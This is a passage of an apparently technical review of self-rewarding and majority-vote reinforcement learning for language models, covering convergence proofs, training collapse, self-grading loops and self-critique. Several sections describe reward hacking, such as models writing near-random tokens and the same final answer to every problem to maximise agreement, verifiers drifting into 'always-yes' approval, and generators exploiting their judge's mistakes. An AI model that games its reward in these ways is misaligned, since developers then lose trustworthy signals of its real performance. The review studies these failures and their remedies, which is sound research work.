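He et al. prove that repeated updates eventually put all the probability on the answer that had the majority at the start, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its share p rises at every step. Under these assumptions, p approaches 1 geometrically, with each step multiplying the remaining share, 1 − p, by e^(−1/β).

These assumptions do not guarantee the result. For example, a share that starts at 40% and halves its distance to 50% at each step keeps rising but never passes 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the full update.

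The stated rate is also correct only for full updates. After a full update, the remaining share is

1 − p′ = (1 − p) / (1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·p).

As p approaches 1, the denominator approaches e^(1/β), which gives the rate in the theorem. In the example above, the remaining share falls from 60% to 36%, 17% and 7%. Each step multiplies the share by a smaller factor (0.59, 0.47, then 0.41), and the factors approach e^(−1), or about 0.37.

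Actual training takes one small step and then votes again. If a step covers a fraction η of the distance, each step near the end multiplies the remaining share by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With η = 0.1 and β = 1, this factor is 0.94, so the remaining share shrinks by about 6% per step instead of 63%. The proof also wrongly treats this final factor as an upper limit for earlier steps, which shrink the remaining share more slowly. The process still converges because p never falls below its starting value, which keeps the remaining share shrinking geometrically at some slower rate.

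Whether the assumption of a stable majority holds depends on the number of samples. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 35% of the time, the second gets more votes than the first in about 36% of eight-sample votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this sampling error from a truly wrong majority. In their main experiments, He and colleagues used eight samples, but they checked their assumptions using 1,024 samples on each of four problems. In that check, the majority answers never changed, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 steps.

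### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Sharpening can raise accuracy even though it adds no information to the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a way to extract knowledge that the model has but cannot easily use. A model can quickly calculate the probability of a given text, but finding its most probable text is computationally intractable in the worst case.

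Picking the most likely token at each step does not solve this problem, because it can miss the most likely complete solution. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first opening has two equally likely continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 30%. The second has one continuation with a probability of 90%, so that complete solution has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely token first selects the 60% opening and misses the 36% solution.

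Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the answer with the highest total probability. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning a model on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. The method works only if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, as they were for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH. The starting model must also give good answers enough probability for them to appear among the samples, a requirement called coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unlikely answers.

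For majority voting, this account suggests a ceiling. If training only concentrates each question's probability on its most common answer, a single attempt should end up as accurate as the original model's majority vote and no better. But He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% with single attempts after training, while a vote among 1,024 samples from the untrained model reached only 50.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. (Their text says these are AIME 2024 results, but the trained scores match those Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.)

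Accuracy can exceed that of the original vote only if the majority answer changes on some questions, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't. The majority answer probably changes because the model answers every question with the same weights, so training on one question changes its answers to others.

He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of 25 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong while its confidence grew. Two problems changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. However, when the model trained on any one of six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had got wrong before training.

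This shows that training on wrong answers can help on other problems, but the two test problems were unusually favourable. They were the same two whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the model was already close to answering them correctly.

### Early gains and later collapse

Early in training, majority votes can work almost as well as an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues found that SRT roughly doubled the average score on three held-out competition sets. With training on the 12,000 problems of MATH or on 919 older AIME problems, SRT matched the best results of ground-truth training. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final ground-truth performance and peaked after 400 to 600 steps.

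Then accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes a majority-vote reward because all its answers match. On MATH, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the penalty and the batch size for each update, across five intrinsic rewards. With majority voting, 32 samples per question led to collapse within 180 steps, while eight samples kept training stable for a full pass through the data. Updating after every example with outdated rewards caused collapse within 20 steps. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

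The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable, but its evidence doesn't quite support that. It says in some places that "all" settings failed and in others that "nearly all" did, and in several tests self-certainty stayed stable without improving much. A run that has not collapsed after one pass may or may not collapse later.

### Slow decline, shortening and repetition

The five rewards failed in three ways. Accuracy declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Voting depends only on the final answer, so the model cannot raise its reward by rewording its reasoning. Self-certainty compares the model's whole distribution with a uniform one. He and colleagues consider this a gentler pressure than maximising the probability of the chosen tokens.

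Answers became too short when the reward was sequence probability. Each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so the model can increase its reward by leaving out reasoning.

The average log-probability and token-entropy rewards led to repetition. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so adding them raises the average even when the reasoning before them has not changed. Dividing by length would fix the shortening problem but not the repetition, since the average log-probability reward already divides by length.

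### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and for 512 problems each held in three repeated runs. No run used between 128 and 512 problems, so the threshold may lie anywhere in that range, and it probably differs between models.

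Training on small sets of problems was stable even when the votes were wrong. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the untrained model gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. After 100 training steps, all the votes were still wrong, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues similarly suggest that, when trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time, so all rewards are equal and learning stops. A large set continues to provide problems on which the model's sampled answers differ.

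Neither account explains why a model would give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) provides a mechanism. Some parameters affect the answer to only one problem, while others shift the answers to all problems in the same direction, for example by making a certain number more likely. With N problems, a shared parameter receives training signal from all of them, while a parameter specific to one problem receives only 1/N of the signal.

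In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, A and B. If p is the probability of A and the model votes with three samples, the average push towards A is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This push is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. If A is at 60% on one problem and 40% on another, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so a parameter shared by both problems receives no net push. If random noise then moves both problems slightly towards A, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, and the net push increases this small shared bias towards A.

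The bias shrinks instead when each problem starts with a strongly favored answer. If A starts at 90% on one problem and 10% on the other, and noise moves these to 91% and 11%, the net push is away from A, which corrects the bias. In the model, a shared bias grows while A is between 21% and 79% on each problem, and shrinks outside that range.

Collapse is therefore a race. Each problem is becoming more confident, which eventually protects it, but the shared bias is growing at the same time. More problems mean that each one gains confidence more slowly, while the shared bias grows at the same rate as before. Ding calculates that collapse begins at approximately

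N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, F₀ is the initial push on each problem, and F* is the largest push possible. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter.

Simulations matched the formula. In one setting with a threshold of about 536 problems, accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold and fell to 50%, no better than guessing, above it. Ding then trained a small neural network to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse.

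The formula was much less reliable for predicting when the network would collapse. The best prediction from the untrained network was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models, so it is still unknown whether it explains the threshold that He and colleagues found.

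### Preventing collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. The peak came at about the same time on every test set, and 1% of the training data was enough to find it. This method needs far fewer labels than training with ground-truth rewards.

They also had the untrained model vote once on every problem and kept those answers fixed throughout training. This method was stable and performed about as well as SRT, which suggests that updating the votes adds little. With fixed answers, a model can't earn a perfect reward by giving every problem the same answer.

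The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, those where the samples agreed most. This needs no labels and kept training stable for three passes through the data. It may work because, according to Ding's theory, problems with strong agreement resist a shared bias.

Another approach is to reward variety. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote keeps only the most common answer and discards how the others were distributed, so an overwhelming vote and a narrow one produce the same label. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how large a bonus for rare answers must be for the model to keep producing them.

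Consider a group of G samples in which all but one agree. The majority answers earn a reward of 1, and the single different answer earns 0. Suppose each answer also earns a bonus of −c·log(its share of the group). The different answer then comes out ahead when

c > 1 / log(G − 1).

With eight samples, the bonus coefficient c must exceed 0.51 to keep the model's answers from all becoming the same.

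The size of the bonus needed also depends on when it is added. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only one sample in eight differs, this roughly triples the majority reward's effect. The division scales up a bonus added beforehand by the same factor, so one added afterwards has to be two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed after 200 steps. With a coefficient of 0.6, adding the bonus before the division cut this to at most 2%, but adding it afterwards had no clear effect.

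The bonus prevented collapse, but single-attempt accuracy was 37%, compared with 48% without the bonus and 35% for the untrained model. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. When a separate verifier chose among 32 samples, the model trained with the bonus scored 57%, the one trained without it 53%, and the untrained model 60%. A developer with a good verifier would have done best here by skipping label-free training.

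A bonus of this kind cannot correct a wrong majority. It treats all answers alike, so in Hwang and Hwang's model of a single problem, the answer that starts as the most probable remains the most probable. The bonus can keep the right answer among the samples, but identifying it requires other information.

### Collapse time as a measure of the starting model

Some models collapse much sooner than others. In He and colleagues' tests, the base Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and the base Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples stayed stable throughout. Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters lasted longer than the version with 4 billion, even though Zuo and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more from short training on test questions.

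He and colleagues propose using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from training with known answers. They measure this time as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with known answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

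Only the training in this test works without labels, although they describe the test as needing none. The measurement compares the model's rewards with true ones, which requires known answers. A developer without labels would have to watch for another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in agreement. Seven models from three families are also too few to show how well the test would work on a new family.

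### Format, habits and spurious rewards

Some of the improvement may not come from the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with ground-truth rewards. Since random rewards carry no information about correctness, a large gain on this model and benchmark does not prove that a reward is good.

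One possible explanation is that the model learns the expected output format. He and colleagues cite work that attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to this. This explanation is most plausible for base models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which more than doubled its MATH-500 score. It is less plausible for models already trained extensively to answer questions. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 in Zuo and colleagues' tests, although that is only about five more of the 30 problems.

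Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen behaviour the model already shows. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps it solve problems. Training algorithms usually clip updates, limiting how far one step can change a token's probability, and this limit can favour behaviour that is already common. But *Checking the Checkers* cites later work that found this effect too small to explain the gains and also found gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

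The model may also have seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the prompt as a possible explanation. It trained models with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Results differed sharply between the two conditions in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which training may then strengthen by chance, even when the question and reward contain no useful information.

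These findings weaken the evidence from Qwen models on MATH-500, but they do not explain all the gains from majority voting. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama models and sometimes made them worse. Majority-vote rewards, by contrast, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 18. The two teams used different training set-ups, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the votes supplied much of the useful signal for these models.

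## A model that grades its own answers

Majority voting works only when a program can compare final answers, so it cannot reward an essay or a letter. In self-rewarding training, a model instead grades its own outputs and is trained to favour those it graded higher. This extends self-generated feedback to almost any task, but the reward then depends on the model's judgement, which the same training can damage.

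### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in January 2024 using Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and the example evaluations mentioned earlier. Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps.

1. A separate chat model, which stays fixed, writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
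2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times over, and the training code averages the grades. The grading prompt adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

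Suppose the four average grades are 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The answers graded 4.3 and 2.0 form the pair, and the other two are left out of training. Adding half a point to every grade would give the same pair, so raising all grades equally does no harm until many answers tie at the maximum. Grades in the wrong order do more damage, because DPO then trains the model to favour the worse answer.

The wording of the grading prompt made a large difference. Before the model had seen any example evaluations, it agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time when it used the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time when the prompt listed quality levels as multiple-choice options.

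### Early results

Two rounds of self-rewarding training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same trend.

The model also became slightly better at judging answers. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, although it received no new examples of judging. But the example evaluations had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from data that people had helped to select.

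But accuracy fell on some other tasks, from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such tasks.

The improvement in judging did not last in a later experiment with more rounds, by a team including several of the same researchers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a self-rewarding model agreed with human judgements 63.0% of the time after the first round, 64.1% after the second, 60.2% after the third and 61.5% after the fourth. When the model also graded its own grades, agreement peaked at 66.6% in the second round and fell to 63.0% by the fourth.

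### Two ways for the reward to rise

If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) is the grade that answer receives, the average reward is

R = Σ π(y) · r(y).

With a frozen judge, training can change only π. When the generator and the verifier share weights, it can change r too.

Suppose that 60% of the model's answers are good and that the verifier, as in the earlier worked example, accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones.

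| | Good answers | Bad answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 0.70 |
| The answers improve | 80% | 40% | 0.80 |
| The verifier becomes lenient | 60% | 65% | 0.80 |

A developer who sees only the reward cannot tell the last two rows apart. In the last row, the verifier accepts good answers only 1.4 times as often as bad ones, down from 2.25 times, so its grades are also less useful in the next round.

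### Grading against a checklist

Dash and colleagues tested this with Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. They trained it on 56,339 prompts containing requirements that a program can check, such as length limits or forbidden words. The reward came from the model's own yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist, and the program only measured the results.

Without safeguards, accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by almost 19 points in 400 steps. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the verifier starts approving almost every item, whether or not the answer satisfies it. Good and bad answers then earn nearly the same reward, so the generator can no longer learn from it.

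Soft-SVeRL, the stabilised method, trains the model as a verifier while also training it to write answers. Some verification examples have known correct verdicts. Others are the model's own recent answers, which the model labels by voting several times on each checklist item. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as unmet if at most 37.5% are, and the training code discards items in between. A separate penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

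| Set-up | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known verdicts, three votes per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Known verdicts, three votes per item, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Known verdicts and the model's own recent answers, three votes | 76.3% |
| Known verdicts and the model's own recent answers, eight votes | 77.0% |

The best version therefore gained about three points, whereas the unprotected one had lost nineteen. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would work for 400. The method also depends on outside input, since another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists and the known verdicts couldn't come from the model's own judgement.

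Stronger verifiers did much better. After 200 steps with the same checklists, external verifiers with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters raised IFEval accuracy to 82.4% and 84.0%, respectively. With a frozen, untrained Command R7B as the verifier, accuracy ended at 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started, so freezing a weak verifier doesn't make its grades informative enough to learn from.

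The source of the checklists also mattered. With the 20-billion-parameter verifier, checklists written by Command R7B itself led to 75.1%, compared with 82.4% for those from DeepSeek-R1. If a checklist omits a requirement or adds an unnecessary one, even a perfect verifier would reward the wrong thing.

Breaking a grade into items can make it more informative. When the 20-billion-parameter verifier judged whole answers, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and 34% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.4. When it judged single items, it accepted 87% of those the answer met and 28% of those the answer didn't meet, a ratio of 3.1. Averaging over several items also cancels some of the random error, if the verifier doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

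Training with the 20-billion-parameter verifier reached 84.2% with checklists and 80.8% with a single verdict on the whole answer. The advantage disappeared with the 120-billion-parameter verifier, when training reached 85.0% with checklists and 85.6% without. A drawback of partial credit is that it gives some reward to answers that miss a requirement.

### How accurate the grades must be

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the accuracy of the grades. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task, in which a good answer refuses harmful requests and contains no dangerous information. Before training, GPT-5, the outside judge, rated 89.9% of the model's answers as safe, and the model's own verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time.

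The researchers then changed some of the first-round verdicts. They lowered the initial agreement with GPT-5 by reversing verdicts that matched GPT-5's, and raised it by correcting ones that didn't. They kept the base model and training recipe the same and ran three rounds of self-rewarding training.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in safe answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (verdicts unchanged) | +2.3 points |
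| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 76.3% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Correcting the model's mistaken verdicts raised the share of safe answers to as much as 95.6%. The researchers changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the accuracy of the verdicts causes the difference.

However, the threshold is not a general rule. Llama-3.2-3B began with 71.8% agreement, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds with no verdicts changed. But on ARC-Challenge, a reasoning benchmark, Qwen3-4B began with 78.5% agreement and still improved slightly, from 32.2% to 34.6%.

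Agreement is also an incomplete measure of a verifier, because training depends on whether the verifier can identify the unsafe answers. Since 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were safe, a verifier that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the model did. But it would have produced no preference pairs, because every answer would have tied.

Measuring agreement does not take many labels. For one trained model, estimates based on 128 answers judged by GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 3.0 points for 32 answers. A sample of 32 would be enough to detect a badly failing verifier, but could easily miss a drop in agreement from 81% to 76%, which turned a small gain into a loss in the main experiment.

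Zhu and colleagues also found that manipulating the training prompts alone could push an otherwise stable loop into collapse.

### What freezing the judge changes

Wrong grades can harm training even if the judge never changes. To separate this direct harm from the effect of shared weights, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frozen judge. Both versions made the same first update from the same altered verdicts. After that, the generator kept training in both, but one version used the current model to grade new answers and the other used a fixed copy of the original model.

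When the initial agreement was 72.1%, the share of safe answers fell by a further 12.8 points after the first update if the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points if it was frozen. The share started at 90%, so these figures and the total changes give its value at each stage.

| Initial agreement | After the shared first update | End, changing judge | End, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
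| 76.3% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| 72.1% | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| 17.0% | 60% | 12% | 54% |

In the middle two rows, the altered verdicts did almost no direct damage, and at 76.3% agreement the first update helped a little. Nearly all the loss came later, after the researchers had stopped altering verdicts. The first update had changed the judge as well as the generator, and the judge's new mistakes went into the next update.

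A short calculation explains how one update can affect both roles. Let a be the gradient of the loss for answering and j the gradient of the loss for judging. Training takes a small step of size η against a, which changes the judging loss by approximately

−η (a · j).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a · j is positive and the judge improves along with the answers. If wrong grades turn the answering gradient far enough away from the other, a · j becomes negative and the judge gets worse. This calculation covers only one step, so it shows how collapse can begin but not that it must continue.

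Freezing the judge does little harm when the feedback loop is working well. With unaltered verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B finished with 92.2% safe answers when the judge could change and 91.5% when it was frozen, a difference small enough that it could be noise.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that lets the judge change slowly. They choose 16 pairs of questions and answers, find the directions in which an update would alter the model's verdicts on them, and halve the part of each update that lies in those directions. Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.9% with this method. The smaller Llama model, whose share of safe answers had collapsed to 45.4%, gave 84.4% safe answers with this method, still below its starting value of 88.6%.

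### Arithmetic puzzles

Self-grading should work best where checking is easy. He and colleagues tested it on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With 2, 6 and 9 and a target of 52, one solution is 6 × 9 − 2. Four numbers allow 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, but checking one takes only three operations and a check that each number is used once.

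The reward in the main test appears to have come from the model itself. After the model wrote a solution, the researchers prompted it to check the solution and return True or False. One sentence in the paper could mean that a scoring program supplied the reward, but elsewhere the paper calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". The researchers used the program to train a comparison model and to track how often the verdicts were right.

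Base Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 puzzles, both solved more of the 1,000 test puzzles when the reward came from self-verification than when it came from average log-probability. The verifier's accuracy fell around step 200, when the generator seemed to be exploiting its mistakes, but then recovered to above 50%. For yes-or-no verdicts, that is only weak evidence that self-verification works. The true success rate is stronger evidence because it kept rising throughout training.

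Success depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only when the prompt included instructions not to look for a new solution and to reject anything that was not a valid expression. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts tested and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The feedback here is self-generated, even though the task is easy to check, because a model's verdict can be wrong, as the fall in accuracy around step 200 shows. He and colleagues instead class it as an external reward, like running a program.

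*RLSR* (2025), which also used Countdown, shows that such a loop can be fragile. Qwen2.5-7B judged its own solutions, and the researchers rewrote the judging prompt several times so that it would accept fewer wrong ones. In at least one run, the model's own reward still drifted away from the true reward and performance got worse. Counting wrongly accepted solutions requires knowing which solutions are wrong, so the choice of prompt probably introduced some outside information.

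### A trained verifier for proofs

Checking a mathematical proof written in ordinary language is much harder, because an argument can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the verifier before relying on its grades.

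Human experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's. But it could give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so experts also graded the verifier's written analyses. The researchers used the grades of the analyses to train a second model, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. With the meta-verifier's feedback, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate.

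The generator began as a copy of the trained verifier and learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. The assessment's share depended on how closely the self-assigned score matched the verifier's and on the quality of the written analysis. If the analysis received full marks, the rewards would be as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
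|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a still higher one for correcting it. Scoring its own answer above the verifier's score lowers its reward, because the reward for self-assessment shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, the researchers had people label new proofs with the help of several machine-written analyses. Later they automated the labeling by running many analyses of each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof received a low score if enough analyses supported that score, and full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws.

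Repeated analysis can catch flaws that a single attempt misses. If one attempt has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent attempts have a 94% chance. But attempts by the same model are not fully independent, and repeating them will not reveal a flaw that the model cannot recognise.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement. Shao and colleagues don't give the total number of expert grades in their account of the method, so it is hard to judge how much human work was saved. Experts were essential at the start, and the automatic labels relied on verifiers that had learned from them.

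The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, with no outside verifier. With a large amount of computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Human experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grading. They show that a model can learn to judge its own work well on a hard task, at least when its training as a judge starts with reliable outside grades.

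### Length and self-preference

Some false grades are random, and averaging several verdicts reduces them. Others are systematic, and a training loop can amplify them.

Length bias is the tendency to grade longer answers higher regardless of quality. Suppose a verifier graded four equally good answers by length alone. If the lengths followed a bell curve, the preferred answer would on average be about one standard deviation longer than the mean, and the rejected one about one standard deviation shorter. Training on such pairs teaches the model to write longer answers, so the next round starts from longer ones.

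Something like this may have happened in the original experiment. The average answer grew in length from 1,092 to 2,552 over two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may explain part of the improvement, since judges such as GPT-4 may also favour longer answers. Pan and colleagues describe a later remedy that combines the grade with information about length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also discarded pairs from the first round whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters.

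Self-preference is the tendency of a model to grade its own text more highly than equally good text from elsewhere. When the model writes all the candidates, a fixed bonus for its own text doesn't change the preference pairs, because every candidate receives it. The bias matters when it favours the model's most typical answers over its less typical ones. Training then makes the typical answers more common, including typical mistakes. A fixed bonus can also do harm when the reward depends on meeting an absolute standard, such as a checklist.

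Several recent results are consistent with such a bias. In the 2025 comparison of verifiers described earlier, models favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Dash and colleagues argue that a verifier is likely to be most overconfident about the answers its generator produces most easily. Their results fit this, since training with Command R7B's fixed verdicts brought no improvement, while training with those of a 20-billion-parameter verifier brought a gain of more than eight points.

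But that verifier was a different, more capable model, so the comparison can't separate self-preference from a general weakness at judging. Zhu and colleagues list self-preference and a bias towards wordy answers among the known faults of model judges, but their experiments measure only overall agreement. A cleaner test would train the same generator twice, once with a frozen copy of its original self as the judge and once with a frozen model from another family that is equally accurate on answers neither judge wrote.

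## Self-critique and revision of written reasoning

A grade can only be used to choose between answers that a model has already written, whereas revising an answer with a written critique can produce a better one. The usual procedure uses three prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer, and answer the question again.

To succeed, the model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. If it notices 80% of its errors, locates half of those and repairs 40% of the ones it has located, it fixes 16% of its wrong answers. It can also do damage by seeing an error in a right answer. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and h the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after revision is

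a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r,

which is an improvement only if r/h > a/(1 − a).

A model that is right half the time gains accuracy from revision if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time must correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Similarly, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that self-checking raises accuracy if the checker's errors stay within certain bounds. The checker can be weak, but it must not reject too many correct steps.

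In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted both kinds of change in 29 open-weight models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points, even though it changed 19.1% of the right answers to wrong ones. By the formula above, a gain that large is possible only if at least 37% of the first answers were wrong.

### Why the early results disagreed

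In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine beat a single draft by 5 to 40 percentage points with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their tasks included speeding up code and writing text that used a given list of words. Faults in such drafts are often easy to see, since a missing word is more obvious than a false step in an argument. The method hardly helped on mathematics.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined reasoning tasks on which other researchers had reported large gains. They found that those researchers had used the known answer to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers and could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without using the known answer in this way.

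| Model and test | First answer | Known answer decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The large gain on CommonsenseQA takes almost no skill at revising. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among those not yet tried, and stopping when a guess matches the known correct answer, would fix half of GPT-3.5's mistakes within two rounds. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

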